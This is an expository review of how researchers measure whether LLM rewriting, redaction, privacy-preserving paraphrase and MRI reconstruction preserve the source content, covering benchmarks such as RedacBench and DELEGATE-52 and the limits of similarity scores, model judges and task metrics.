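Many evaluations of rewritten text measure recall but not precision. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) also began with recall alone, then added a check on precision. The benchmark contains 187 security policies, such as a rule that instructors' names are confidential, and 514 texts drawn from student essays, emails from the energy company Enron, and emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. A model has to remove whatever the policy forbids and keep everything else.

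A language model drafted a list of 8,053 claims that a reader could infer from the texts, and two experts corrected it. After the redaction, another model checks which claims a reader could still infer. The *security* score is the share of sensitive claims that a reader can no longer infer. The *utility* score is the share of other claims that a reader can still infer, so it measures recall. When GPT-4.1 masked sensitive words, utility was 82.0% and security was 36.4%. When it rewrote the text to remove sensitive content, utility was 55.1% after one round and 44.4% after two, while security rose to 77.0%.

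One sample email recommends an employee for an award. According to the original, the employee worked seven days a week for about two months and was often in the office before 4 a.m. A rewrite by a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, replaces this with a phrase about "exceptional dedication". The rewrite loses the details, but this wouldn't lower precision because the phrase follows from the original.

Utility doesn't measure anything the model adds, so Jeon and colleagues ran a *reverse-entailment check* on GPT-4.1's rewrites. They extracted a new list of claims from the redacted text and tested whether the original text supported each one. Of 4,460 claims, 150 (3.4%) had no support, although the model's instructions prohibited adding facts.

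That figure includes pseudonyms, such as "Alice" for "Patti", so it mixes intended changes with fabrications. Replacing the names in the source with the pseudonyms before the comparison would have separated the two. A low average also shows little about how the unsupported claims are spread across texts. If each text yields about ten claims, 3.4% could mean one unsupported claim in every third text.

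### Comparing fields

A program can avoid some of these judgments by *parsing* both records (converting them into the same set of fields) and comparing them field by field. For the warfarin note, the fields might be drug, dose, symptom, start date and decision.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built parsers of this kind for 52 types of document. The recipe parser extracts ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, while rewriting it as 0.2 kg has no effect. The researchers tested each parser by removing parts of a document and checking that the score fell in proportion.

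Comparing fields misses changes to any information the parser doesn't extract. If the parser for the warfarin note doesn't record who supplied the ibuprofen, the comparison won't show that the note now names a doctor instead of the daughter. Someone also has to write a parser for each type of document, which is much easier for a ledger than for a doctor's free-text notes.

### Round trips

Comparing fields works when both versions should have the same content in the same form. But a model may have reorganized the document, as the user asked, and then there is nothing to compare the result with unless an expert writes out the correct answer. *Round-trip testing* avoids this cost. The model carries out an edit and then, in a separate session, reverses it. If $T$ is the edit and $T^{-1}$ its reversal, the score is

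$$\text{sim}\left(x,\; T^{-1}(T(x))\right)$$

where $\text{sim}$ compares the final version with the original and equals 1 if their content is the same. One of the tasks that Laban and colleagues set uses the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organization. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then merges the files back into one list by date.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the edit was good. A model that returned the ledger unchanged both times would also score 1. To check for this, Laban and colleagues used a model to classify 12,409 individual editing steps. The classifier found an attempt at all or part of the task in 94% of them. In 17% the attempt was only partial, which probably made the edit easier to reverse and the scores slightly too high.

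Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model translates the warfarin note into Spanish and writes 12 March as 3/12, which a Spanish reader will take to mean 3 December. If the model then turns 3/12 back into 12 March, the round trip is perfect even though the Spanish version was wrong. A low score also doesn't show whether the damage happened on the way out or on the way back.

Many transformations cannot be reversed, which is the most serious limit of round-trip scoring for transformed data. For example, nobody can recover a full consultation from its summary. For these transformations, a round-trip score can at most indicate how reliably a model handles similar documents.

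### DELEGATE-52

Laban and colleagues used round trips and parsers to build DELEGATE-52, which they published in April 2026. Its 52 domains include accounting, crystallography, genealogy, subtitles and sheet music. It has 310 test cases. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and some related documents that the model doesn't need. A full run chains ten round trips, so the model edits the document 20 times, and each error carries over into the next edit.

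They tested 19 models. These are some of the average scores, out of 100:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of about 25 points over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the first figure as 25% of the document's content, but it is more precisely a drop in a weighted score that counts both wrong and missing content.

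Results varied greatly by domain. A model counted as ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Seventeen of the 19 models met that standard for Python code, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing documents the task didn't need raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools for running code and editing files instead lowered the score from 71.5 to 68.3, although the tool setup was basic.

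Most of the damage was sudden. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while many others did almost no harm. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had at least one such failure. A good average over a large collection can therefore hide a minority of badly damaged records.

Laban and colleagues' second finding was that weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest models' errors were mostly in content that was still there. They counted items such as ingredients or steps before and after each round trip, treated a fall in the number as deletion, and attributed the rest of the loss to wrong content. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to notice, since a document with an altered amount still looks complete.

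For data that a model rewrites only once, the scores after two edits are a better guide than the loss of 25 points. The long runs matter more for records that pass through several models, such as a scribe, then an anonymizer, then a summarizer. Early scores don't predict late ones well. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

The paper drew much discussion, and the research group replied in May 2026 in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The reply describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users got what they needed. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialized tools. That is plausible, especially since the group tested only a simple set of tools, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much these measures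 help.

Newer models probably also do better. All 19 models were available by spring 2026, and OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

### Similarity scores

Parsers take work to build, so many developers use general measures of similarity instead. The oldest kind counts shared words. Changing only the dose in the warfarin note leaves 35 of its 36 words unchanged, a 97% overlap, while a faithful paraphrase in new words would score much lower. *AgentStealth* uses word overlap to guide its anonymizer. If overlap falls too far in one round, the next prompt includes a warning to preserve more of the original. Changing a dose would rarely lower the overlap enough to trigger that warning.

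*Embedding* similarity is meant to solve the problem of paraphrases. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. With $u$ and $v$ for the two lists, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This handles synonyms well, but one list has to represent the whole document, so a single wrong number in a long note barely changes the list.

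Laban and colleagues tested how well such general measures could replace their parsers by comparing each one with the field-by-field score on 9,851 edited documents. They also asked GPT 5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how closely the two versions matched in meaning. Its ratings had the highest rank correlation with the field-by-field score, at 0.634.

Some of that agreement came from easy cases, such as documents that had lost half their length. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original, GPT 5.4's correlation fell to 0.474, or about 22% of the variance. Simple word-based measures reached about 0.40, and BERTScore reached only 0.284, probably because it uses just the first 512 tokens. The paper's statement that general measures explain at most 25% of the variance applies only to these harder cases, since GPT 5.4's ratings explained about 40% over the full sample.

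The parsers also make mistakes, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the errors of the general measures followed a pattern. Word-based measures penalized harmless rewording, while embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. These undeserved high scores are the more dangerous fault for someone deciding whether to trust a record.

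RedacBench shows the same weakness. Jeon and colleagues asked a model to rate how similar GPT-4.1's redacted texts were to the originals. Texts after one round of rewriting scored higher than texts with masked words (80.2 versus 77.5), although they kept fewer of the non-sensitive claims (55.1% versus 82.0%). The rewritten texts were more fluent, which may have influenced the rating.

### Judges that disagree with each other

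A model judge can be too lenient or too strict, and readers can't tell which from its score alone. When Jeon and colleagues had a model rate the faithfulness of the redacted texts, every method scored between 99.2 and 99.8, so the ratings were useless for telling the methods apart.

They also repeated their main measurement with different models as the checker. On the same masked texts, 82.0% of the non-sensitive claims survived according to GPT-4.1-mini, and 36.8% according to GPT-5. Both models were instructed to accept a claim if the text states it or if it "can be necessarily inferred". Jeon and colleagues say that larger models applied this more strictly. Part of the gap probably arises because many of the claims were already inferences from the original text. For example, a text may mention that the writer attended a meeting at a company, and the claim may be that the writer works there.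 A strict checker could reject that claim even when given the full original text.

Mulakkayala and colleagues found strictness of a more extreme kind. Of the 916 answers that they studied, human annotators had marked 176 as free of unsupported content. Three model judges nevertheless reported unsupported content in most of them:

| Judge | Share of the 176 clean answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74.4% |
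| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97.7% |

These rates would probably be lower on ordinary text. An automatic detector had already flagged all 916 answers, so the 176 were ones that models tend to flag. The annotators may also have missed some real errors. Each judge counted an answer as faulty if it flagged even one passage, which makes long answers more likely to be counted. Still, the judges also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 between pairs of judges.

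An overly strict checker can do harm if developers act on its results. The repair system, which relied on the claim checker, edited 83.5% of the clean answers. The version that deleted unsupported claims removed about a quarter of their text. Another version replaced claims with passages from the source document. In one case, it swapped a remark about a restaurant's atmosphere for a sentence about its menu. The source supported the new sentence, but the answer no longer made its original point.

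Model judges were more reliable for comparisons. All three ranked the repair methods in the same order, and the checkers in RedacBench agreed on how the redaction methods ranked. A developer can therefore reasonably use a judge to choose between two anonymizers. Before reporting that 9% or 35% of a collection's claims are false, the developer would have to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who had read both versions of a sample.

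### Plausible records

Human experts can recognize medical errors that a model overlooks, but only if their task allows it. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained a language model to recommend treatments for liver cancer. About 30,000 of their cases came from SEER, an American cancer registry that records a limited set of facts about each patient, such as age, tumor size, stage and months of survival. They used a language model to expand these entries into narratives that read like hospital records.

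Three senior liver specialists then rated 140 of the narratives from 1 to 5 on six questions, including whether the grade of liver function was plausible given the laboratory results, whether the imaging report was realistic, and whether the whole record made sense as one patient's story. The average rating was 4.81, and 96% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

None of the six questions involved comparing a narrative with its registry entry. If the model had changed a tumor from 3 cm to 5 cm and kept the rest of the story consistent, the ratings could have been just as high. Cui and colleagues conclude only that the records are clinically plausible and internally consistent. But a reader who sees "fidelity score 4.81" could easily take it to mean that the records match their sources.

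Plausibility is a particularly weak check on language models because they learn to produce what usually comes next. In the warfarin example, the patient has nosebleeds, and the doctor continues the drug in the original note but stops it in the rewritten one. A specialist who saw only the decision in each note might well find stopping the drug more natural, and could rate the false version higher than the true one.

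Raters can measure fidelity if they see the source. The specialists could have checked each narrative's age, tumor size and stage against the registry entry, but not the details missing from the registry, which the language model had to invent. Such details may still help to train a model, and Cui and colleagues tested their model on 6,668 real patients from 12 Chinese hospitals. But a researcher who used the narratives to study liver function in American patients would partly be studying the language model's guesses.

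## Evidence from rewritten text

Researchers can tell whether a task score would have revealed semantic corruption only by measuring both on the same rewritten texts. Liu and colleagues did this with hospital notes from MIMIC, a collection of anonymized patient records widely used in medical AI research. Three models (Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen-2.5) rewrote the notes both whole and in chunks of about 150 words.

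The researchers then trained classifiers for four tasks, once on the original notes and once on each set of rewrites. The first two tasks were to predict which patients would die in hospital and which would return within 30 days. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier gives a higher risk to a random patient who died (or returned) than to one who didn't, so random guessing gets 0.5. The third task was to choose one of 369 hospital billing groups. The fourth was to pick every code that applied to the patient from a list of 7,942 standard medical codes. Its score, F1, is high only if most of the chosen codes are right and few of the right codes are missing.

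| Task | Original notes | Rewritten whole | Rewritten in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| Return within 30 days (AUROC) | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.62 to 0.65 |
| Billing group (accuracy) | 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Medical codes (F1) | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the first three tasks that the rewrites preserved the key clinical information. That seems right for deaths in hospital, but the result for returning patients is weaker evidence because the classifier did little better than guessing even on the original notes. Its 95% confidence interval on those notes ran from 0.57 to 0.69, so a rewrite could lose a good deal of relevant detail without a detectable change in the score. Qwen's rewrites were an exception in the billing-group task, where accuracy was about 2 points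 lower than on the originals and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

F1 for medical coding fell much more, by between 4 and 11 points when the models rewrote whole notes. A patient's risk of dying depends on how ill they are overall, which many sentences in a note reflect, but a code for one complication may depend on a single phrase.

The score for predicting returns stayed stable as the models rephrased their own output over five rounds, but the coding score kept falling, in some cases by a large margin. Anyone who monitored only the return-prediction score would have missed the loss of detail.

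### Fact-checking 25 of the notes

Liu and colleagues also measured claim-level precision and recall, using Gemini 2.5 to split the notes into claims and compare them. They checked more than 10,000 claims, but these came from only 25 notes (10 radiology reports and 15 discharge summaries). They also checked the chunked version, but only for the five discharge summaries longer than 2,000 words.

| Rewrites | Precision | Recall | Claims per note |
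|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all 25 notes, whole | 0.90 | 0.59 | 68 |
| Llama, 5 long notes, whole | 0.90 | 0.31 | 101 |
| Llama, 5 long notes, in chunks | 0.87 | 0.79 | 297 |
| Mistral, all 25 notes, whole | 0.97 | 0.81 | 105 |
| Mistral, 5 long notes, whole | 0.96 | 0.72 | 186 |
| Mistral, 5 long notes, in chunks | 0.94 | 0.78 | 251 |

Llama's rewrites of the long summaries lost more than two thirds of the original claims. Yet this loss did not clearly lower the score of the classifier that predicted returning patients, which also used discharge summaries. The classifier scored 0.60 on Llama's rewrites and 0.63 on the originals, a difference well within the margin of error.

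The coding score was a better measure of lost content. Rewriting in chunks raised Llama's recall on the long notes from 0.31 to 0.79, and its coding score over the whole collection rose from 0.46 to 0.54. Mistral, which had higher recall than Llama on whole notes, also had a higher coding score.

Chunking raised the coding score but lowered precision. Llama's precision fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, but the chunked rewrites also contain far more claims. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 10 unsupported claims per long note when Llama rewrote the note whole, and 39 when it rewrote the note in chunks. For Mistral, the number rises from about 8 to 16. A developer who chose between the methods by coding score would choose chunking, and would get more complete notes with many more unsupported claims.

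A plausible reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that a model that sees only 150 words lacks the context in the rest of the note, so it sometimes guesses. Llama's chunked rewrites were also much longer than their sources, averaging 482 words per note compared with about 300.

### What the models got wrong

The paper classifies a sample of 20 claims that the automatic check had counted as unsupported. The most common error was misreading the clinical context, which accounted for nine claims. Three claims had errors in numbers, three had errors in timing, three were fabricated, and the remaining two were correct.

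One misinterpretation changed a likely area of dead tissue to one "confirmed" by an MRI scan. A classifier would probably assign the same code to both versions. In a numerical error, a blood pressure of 142 became a breathing rate of 142 per minute. The fabrications included a change to a patient's cholesterol medication and the name "Mr. John Doe", which a model inserted where the anonymized source had a blank.

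The exact precision figures are uncertain because both the splitting and the checking depended on Gemini models, and no clinician compared the full notes. Checkers tend to agree more about which method is better than about how many claims are false, so the comparison between whole notes and chunks is more reliable than any single number in the table.

Notes with false claims can still make good training data. Liu and colleagues added Mistral's chunked rewrites to the original training notes and tested the resulting classifier on original notes. F1 rose only from 0.564 to 0.570 for all codes together, but for the 391 rarest codes it nearly tripled, from 0.036 to 0.104, though it remained low. The rewrites gave the classifier more examples of how doctors describe rare conditions, and invented details mattered little for that purpose.

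### Rewriting under differential privacy

Some anonymizers come with a mathematical privacy guarantee. *Differential privacy* requires a randomized procedure $M$ to produce any given output $v$ with similar probability from any two originals $c$ and $c'$:

$$\frac{\Pr[M(c) = v]}{\Pr[M(c') = v]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can infer about the original from the output, and the more random the output has to be.

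The two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon = 10$.

In *DP-MLM*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024) built an anonymizer that rewrites a text one word at a time. It hides a word, has a language model score the possible replacements, and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. In one example, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow." The value of $\varepsilon$ applies to each word, and the values add up over a text.

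They tested it at five settings on standard language tasks. One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another, STS-B, was to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The STS-B score is the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the embedding similarity between the original film-review sentences and their rewrites.

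| $\varepsilon$ per word | Sentiment accuracy | Rating of meaning | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 95.7% | 84.6 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 86.1% | 60.8 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 86.2% | 34.7 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 84.1% | 26.2 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 76.5% | 12.4 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 68.5% | 6.1 | 0.17 |

Over the full range, all the scores fall together, so a very low sentiment score would have been a fair warning of lost meaning. Between 250 and 100, however, sentiment accuracy didn't change, while the meaning score fell by 26 points. A positive word often has positive substitutes, so replacing it may preserve the sentiment even if the sentence now describes something else.

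The settings that largely preserved sentiment also offer almost no formal privacy. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the privacy guarantee allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of about $10^{43}$ depending on the original word.

### An Elvis story that became a Beatles story

News articles show more plainly what can happen to the content. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, rewrote 3,147 BBC articles and trained a classifier to sort the results into five topics, such as politics and entertainment. They compared methods of three kinds:

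- DP-BART adds random noise to the internal values from which a model then writes the new text.
- DP-Prompt has a model paraphrase the text and randomizes its choice of words.
- PrivFill hides one sentence at a time and has a model write a plausible replacement from the sentences around it. It has no formal guarantee, but a version called PrivFillDP adds one by randomizing the choice of words.

Perplexity, in the last column below, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is low for ordinary prose and very high for random strings of words.

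| Method | Topic correct | Similarity to the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 98.5% | 1.00 | 24 |
| PrivFill, largest T5 model | 98.2% | 0.80 | 27 |
| PrivFillDP, $\varepsilon = 2$ per token | 96.6% | 0.65 | 309 |
| PrivFillDP, $\varepsilon = 1.33$ per token | 90.0% | 0.35 | 6,856 |
| DP-BART, $\varepsilon = 1000$ per article | 89.4% | 0.45 | 11 |
| DP-BART, $\varepsilon = 500$ per article | 46.7% | 0.17 | 24 |
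| DP-Prompt, $\varepsilon = 1.33$ per token | 29.3% | 0.20 | 9,895 |

One of the articles reported on celebrations for Elvis Presley's 70th birthday, including a three-day convention in Blackpool. The stricter version of PrivFillDP turned it into a long string of fragments, such as "elephant sick Von epitomai beat Echo Lincoln". The classifier still identified the correct topic for 90% of the articles this method rewrote, probably because a few words such as "festival" and "fan" remained.

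DP-BART at $\varepsilon = 1000$ produced grammatical sentences about the wrong musicians, such as "the best way to make the Beatles is to have them in a car". Topic accuracy was 89.4%, and perplexity was lower than for the originals, so checking topic and fluency would have raised little concern.

PrivFill without the guarantee produced the most convincing version, an article reporting Elvis's 61st birthday, a concert in Liverpool and a ceremony at an "Elvis Ranch" in Acapulco. The article is still entertainment news, and topic accuracy with this method was within half a point of accuracy on the originals.

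PrivFill is an extreme case because it is built to replace a text's content. Meisenbacher and colleagues say they did not try to verify the rewritten content, and they advise caution in releasing it.

PrivFill also reversed the roles of two people in a football report. In the original, Newcastle's manager, Alan Pardew, head-butted the Hull City player David Meyler and apologized. In PrivFill's version, Pardew goes to hospital after Meyler "flung his head" into him.

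### Scores that survive for the wrong reason

Some task scores in these experiments held up because the task didn't depend much on the rewritten text. The football report comes from a test in which a classifier decides whether one document follows from another. Guessing would score about 50%. The classifier's accuracy was 86.9% on the originals and still 75.1% on DP-BART's output at $\varepsilon = 500$, although that version of the football report consists largely of phrases such as "I have no skin in the skin". The researchers had rewritten only the first document in each pair, so the classifier could probably guess many answers from the second.

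Unbalanced labels cause a similar problem. In one set of Yelp reviews, 1,618 of the 1,730 test reviews were positive, so a classifier that always predicts "positive" is right 93.5% of the time. The output of several privacy-preserving methods, including DP-Prompt at its strictest setting, had that same sentiment score, only 1.5 points below the 95.0% for the original reviews. Yet DP-Prompt turned one rave review about a pair of glasses into a jumble of unconnected words.

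Readers can easily avoid this mistake by comparing each score with the score for always guessing the most common label. The film-review sentences in the 2024 experiments were split almost evenly between labels, so the fall from 95.7% to 68.5% there is more informative than the small loss on Yelp.

### One rewrite, four very different scores

Modern language models rarely produce gibberish, but their rewrites can still do well on one task and badly on another, as the *Tau-Eval* results for Llama showed. Loiseau and colleagues gave each model one of two instructions: replace personal details, or disguise the author's style. Both instructions asked the model to preserve the original meaning. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash:

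| Text | Film-review sentiment | Medical inference (MedNLI) | Hate speech | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2 | 66.3 | 83.0 | 98.5 |
| Personal details replaced | 94.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 77.1 |
| Style disguised | 95.2 | 46.2 | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

With the style disguised, the sentiment score didn't change at all, while the fake-news score fell most of the way to guessing.

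The scores may have fallen for different reasons, though. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that hate-speech detection suffered because the models' safety training discourages them from reproducing harmful content. If so, the rewrites toned down what people had written, and the lower score reflects a real change of meaning. The fake-news classifier may instead have relied on style, which the models were told to change. Its score could then collapse even if the rewrites kept every fact. Without checking those facts, it is hard to know whether the score fell because the meaning changed or only the style.

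The general text measures that tracked task performance so unevenly in *Tau-Eval* don't settle this either. Their rank correlation with the task scores is Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Averaged over eight tasks, $\tau$ ranged from 0.42 for a measure of grammatical quality to 0.58 for ROUGE, which counts shared words. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.58 means that the measure ranks the better of two methods higher 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

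The figure can be much lower for single tasks. ROUGE had a $\tau$ of only 0.10 for hate speech, which is close to chance. It also did poorly on film reviews, at 0.35, but this is weaker evidence against it because nearly all the methods scored between 92% and 96% on sentiment, leaving little difference for a similarity measure to predict.

### Text that is meant to be about something else

A low similarity score can be intentional. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (Mao and Zhao, September 2026) presents CROSS-MAP, which makes a text as different from its source as possible while keeping it useful for answering questions. It is for people who want help from a commercial language model without showing it their private data.

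The method works in four steps:

1. A small model on the user's own computer moves the text into another subject area and records each replacement in a dictionary. For example, "the thief robs the bank" becomes "the waiter wipes the table".
2. The user sends only the new text and a matching question to the commercial model.
3. The commercial model answers in terms of the new text, for instance that the waiter wipes the table.
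4. A second local model uses the dictionary to turn the answer back into one about the thief.

On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, CROSS-MAP gave 93.0% correct answers, and HAS, an earlier method that hides only selected details, gave 91.8%. The average distance between the original and transformed text (1 minus their embedding similarity) was 0.75 for CROSS-MAP and 0.24 for HAS. Across four question sets, 3.1% of the sensitive phrases remained in CROSS-MAP's texts and 63.1% in HAS's.

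The dissimilarity here is deliberate, so counting it as semantic corruption would be wrong. Mao and Zhao train the local model with a reward for increasing it. Nobody is supposed to read the transformed text as a record of what happened, and the user still has the original.

The 93.0% score is for the whole chain, including the dictionary. As with the table of substitutions for the customer-service conversations, it doesn't apply when someone receives only the transformed text.

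CROSS-MAP works less well when a task depends on what the words mean. Mao and Zhao tested it on CommonGen, where a model writes a sentence using a given set of concepts. The share of concepts that appeared in the final sentence fell from 93% to 89%, and word overlap with the reference sentences fell from 0.59 to 0.41. For summaries of news articles, BERTScore barely fell, from 0.882 to 0.877, but a summary can score well on that measure even if some details are wrong.

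### Medical notes that were worse than none

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker could learn from anonymized records. It therefore counts every surviving claim as a leak, whereas a fidelity check would count it as a success. One of its datasets is MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, each with a description of a patient.

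The researchers assumed that an attacker already knew three facts about a patient. A search program used these facts to find the best match among the anonymized descriptions, and a language model then compared the match with the original, claim by claim. After a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure had removed the personal details, 74% of the original information could still be inferred. When the researchers instead trained GPT-2 on the descriptions and had it generate new ones, 48% could be inferred.

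The researchers measured usefulness by having a language model answer the exam questions using the anonymized descriptions. The model did worse with descriptions generated under differential privacy than with no patient description. A likely reason is that false symptoms steered it towards wrong answers, whereas without a description it could use general medical knowledge and the wording of the options.

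Here the task score reflected the loss of content. Differential privacy gave the strongest protection, so the least information about the original patients survived, and the exam score fell accordingly. The questions were written so that the answers depended on details of the patient, such as age, symptoms and test results. A task that required only the medical specialty might well not have revealed the damage, just as the BBC topic task did not.

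### How many studies checked both

All six studies scored rewritten text on a task, but only two compared individual claims with the source. Xin and colleagues checked whether the original claims had survived. Liu and colleagues also looked for claims that the rewrite had added, in 25 notes. The other four studies used similarity scores, perplexity, counts of surviving phrases or sample outputs. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* also had annotators look for invented facts in 100 texts, so three studies checked content directly.

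A sample of 25 notes is too small to test whether the notes that kept their labels were more faithful than those that lost them. Averages can't show this either, and a researcher deciding whether to trust a particular record needs to know it. *Tau-Eval* has nine anonymizers for each of its two instructions, which is enough to test whether better task scores go with fewer invented facts, but it doesn't count invented facts.

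The models are also old or small by current standards. Liu and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, partly because a hospital could run them on its own machines. Much of the work on differential privacy used models from 2022 or earlier. Newer models would probably invent and omit less, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to them.

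## Evidence from reconstructed medical images

Researchers who work on medical scans can often see exactly what a model changed, because they start from a complete scan. An MRI scanner measures the *spatial frequencies* in a slice of the body, from broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine edges (high frequencies), and a computer converts these measurements into an image. Taking the measurements is slow, and the patient has to lie still. To shorten the scan, researchers can collect only a quarter or an eighth of the measurements and have a model supply the rest.

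Researchers test such a model by deleting most of the measurements from a complete scan and comparing the model's reconstruction with the image from the full data. The complete scan is the source record, and the reconstruction is the transformed record.

### How a model adds or erases structures

Write $x$ for the true image and $A$ for the measuring process, so that the scanner records $Ax$. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, many different images fit them equally well. Any reconstruction $\hat x$ splits into two parts:

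$$\hat x = A^{+}A\hat x + (I - A^{+}A)\hat x$$

Here $A^{+}$ is the closest available reversal of $A$, and $I$ leaves an image unchanged. The first part can be checked against the measurements. The second part contains everything the scanner didn't measure, and the model fills it in using what it learned from other patients' scans.

Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels. If their true values are 9 and 1, a bright spot next to dark tissue, the scanner records 10. A model trained mostly on even, healthy tissue might return 5 and 5, which erases the spot. If the true values were 5 and 5, a model trained on many bright spots might return 9 and 1, which invents one. Both answers add up to 10, so comparing them with the measurement reveals no error. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same is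 true of real scans. Papers often check a reconstruction against the measurements, but this can't detect errors in what the scanner didn't measure.

Both kinds of error appeared in the fastMRI competitions, which New York University and Facebook ran with scans from real patients. The 2019 competition used knee scans. Knoll, Murrell and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, show a patient with a torn meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee. The tear is visible in the complete scan but not in the reconstructions made from an eighth of the measurements. The organizers had not expected usable images from so few measurements. But a small bony growth in another patient's knee disappeared from all four leading teams' reconstructions even when they had a quarter of the measurements.

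A detail may be missing from a reconstructed image because the measurements never contained it, not because the model lost it. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020) therefore uses the term "false negative features" only for small details that the measurements contained and the reconstruction lost. A doctor who sees only the final image doesn't see the detail in either case.

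*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) lists hallucinations among the common failures in the 2020 competition, which used brain scans. In one case, a model added what looked like an extra groove between the folds of the brain. According to *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), many of the top models produced hallucinations, some of which made abnormal structures look normal. The competition's ranking score, SSIM, didn't reveal them.

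### Why pixel scores miss small lesions

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images and averages the results, with 1 for identical images. The other common score is PSNR, measured in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

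Both scores are averages over the whole image, so a small lesion has little effect on them. Mai and colleagues calculate how little for PSNR. If a lesion takes up a fraction $f$ of the brain, and the squared error there is $r$ times as large as elsewhere, erasing it changes PSNR by

$$|\Delta\text{PSNR}| = 10\log_{10}\left(1 + f(r-1)\right)$$

A small stroke of 100 mm³ is about 6 mm across and takes up roughly 0.007% of a 1.4-liter brain. With $r = 100$, erasing it changes PSNR by 0.03 dB. The paper describes this as below the precision with which researchers usually report PSNR. That is a slight overstatement, because two decimal places would show it, but PSNR varies by far more than 0.03 dB from one scan to the next. The value of $r$ is also assumed rather than measured, and with $r = 1{,}000$ the change would be 0.3 dB.

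### The case for judging images by a task

This weakness of pixel scores is the best argument for task metrics. Doctors order a scan to answer a question, and most pixels don't affect the answer. Decades before deep learning, the imaging scientist Harrison Barrett and colleagues concluded that image quality can be defined only relative to a diagnostic task. On this view, a grainy scan that shows the tumor is better than a smooth one that doesn't.

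To measure quality in this sense, researchers have to choose a task and an *observer*, which can be a radiologist or a program. In a *detection task*, the observer looks at scans with and without a certain kind of lesion and scores how likely each scan is to contain one.

Using these scores to make decisions requires a threshold above which a scan counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more lesions but causes more false alarms. The *ROC curve* plots the share of lesions caught against the share of lesion-free scans wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve is the AUROC, which Liu and colleagues also used for their hospital notes. It equals the chance that a random scan with the lesion scores higher than a random scan without it.

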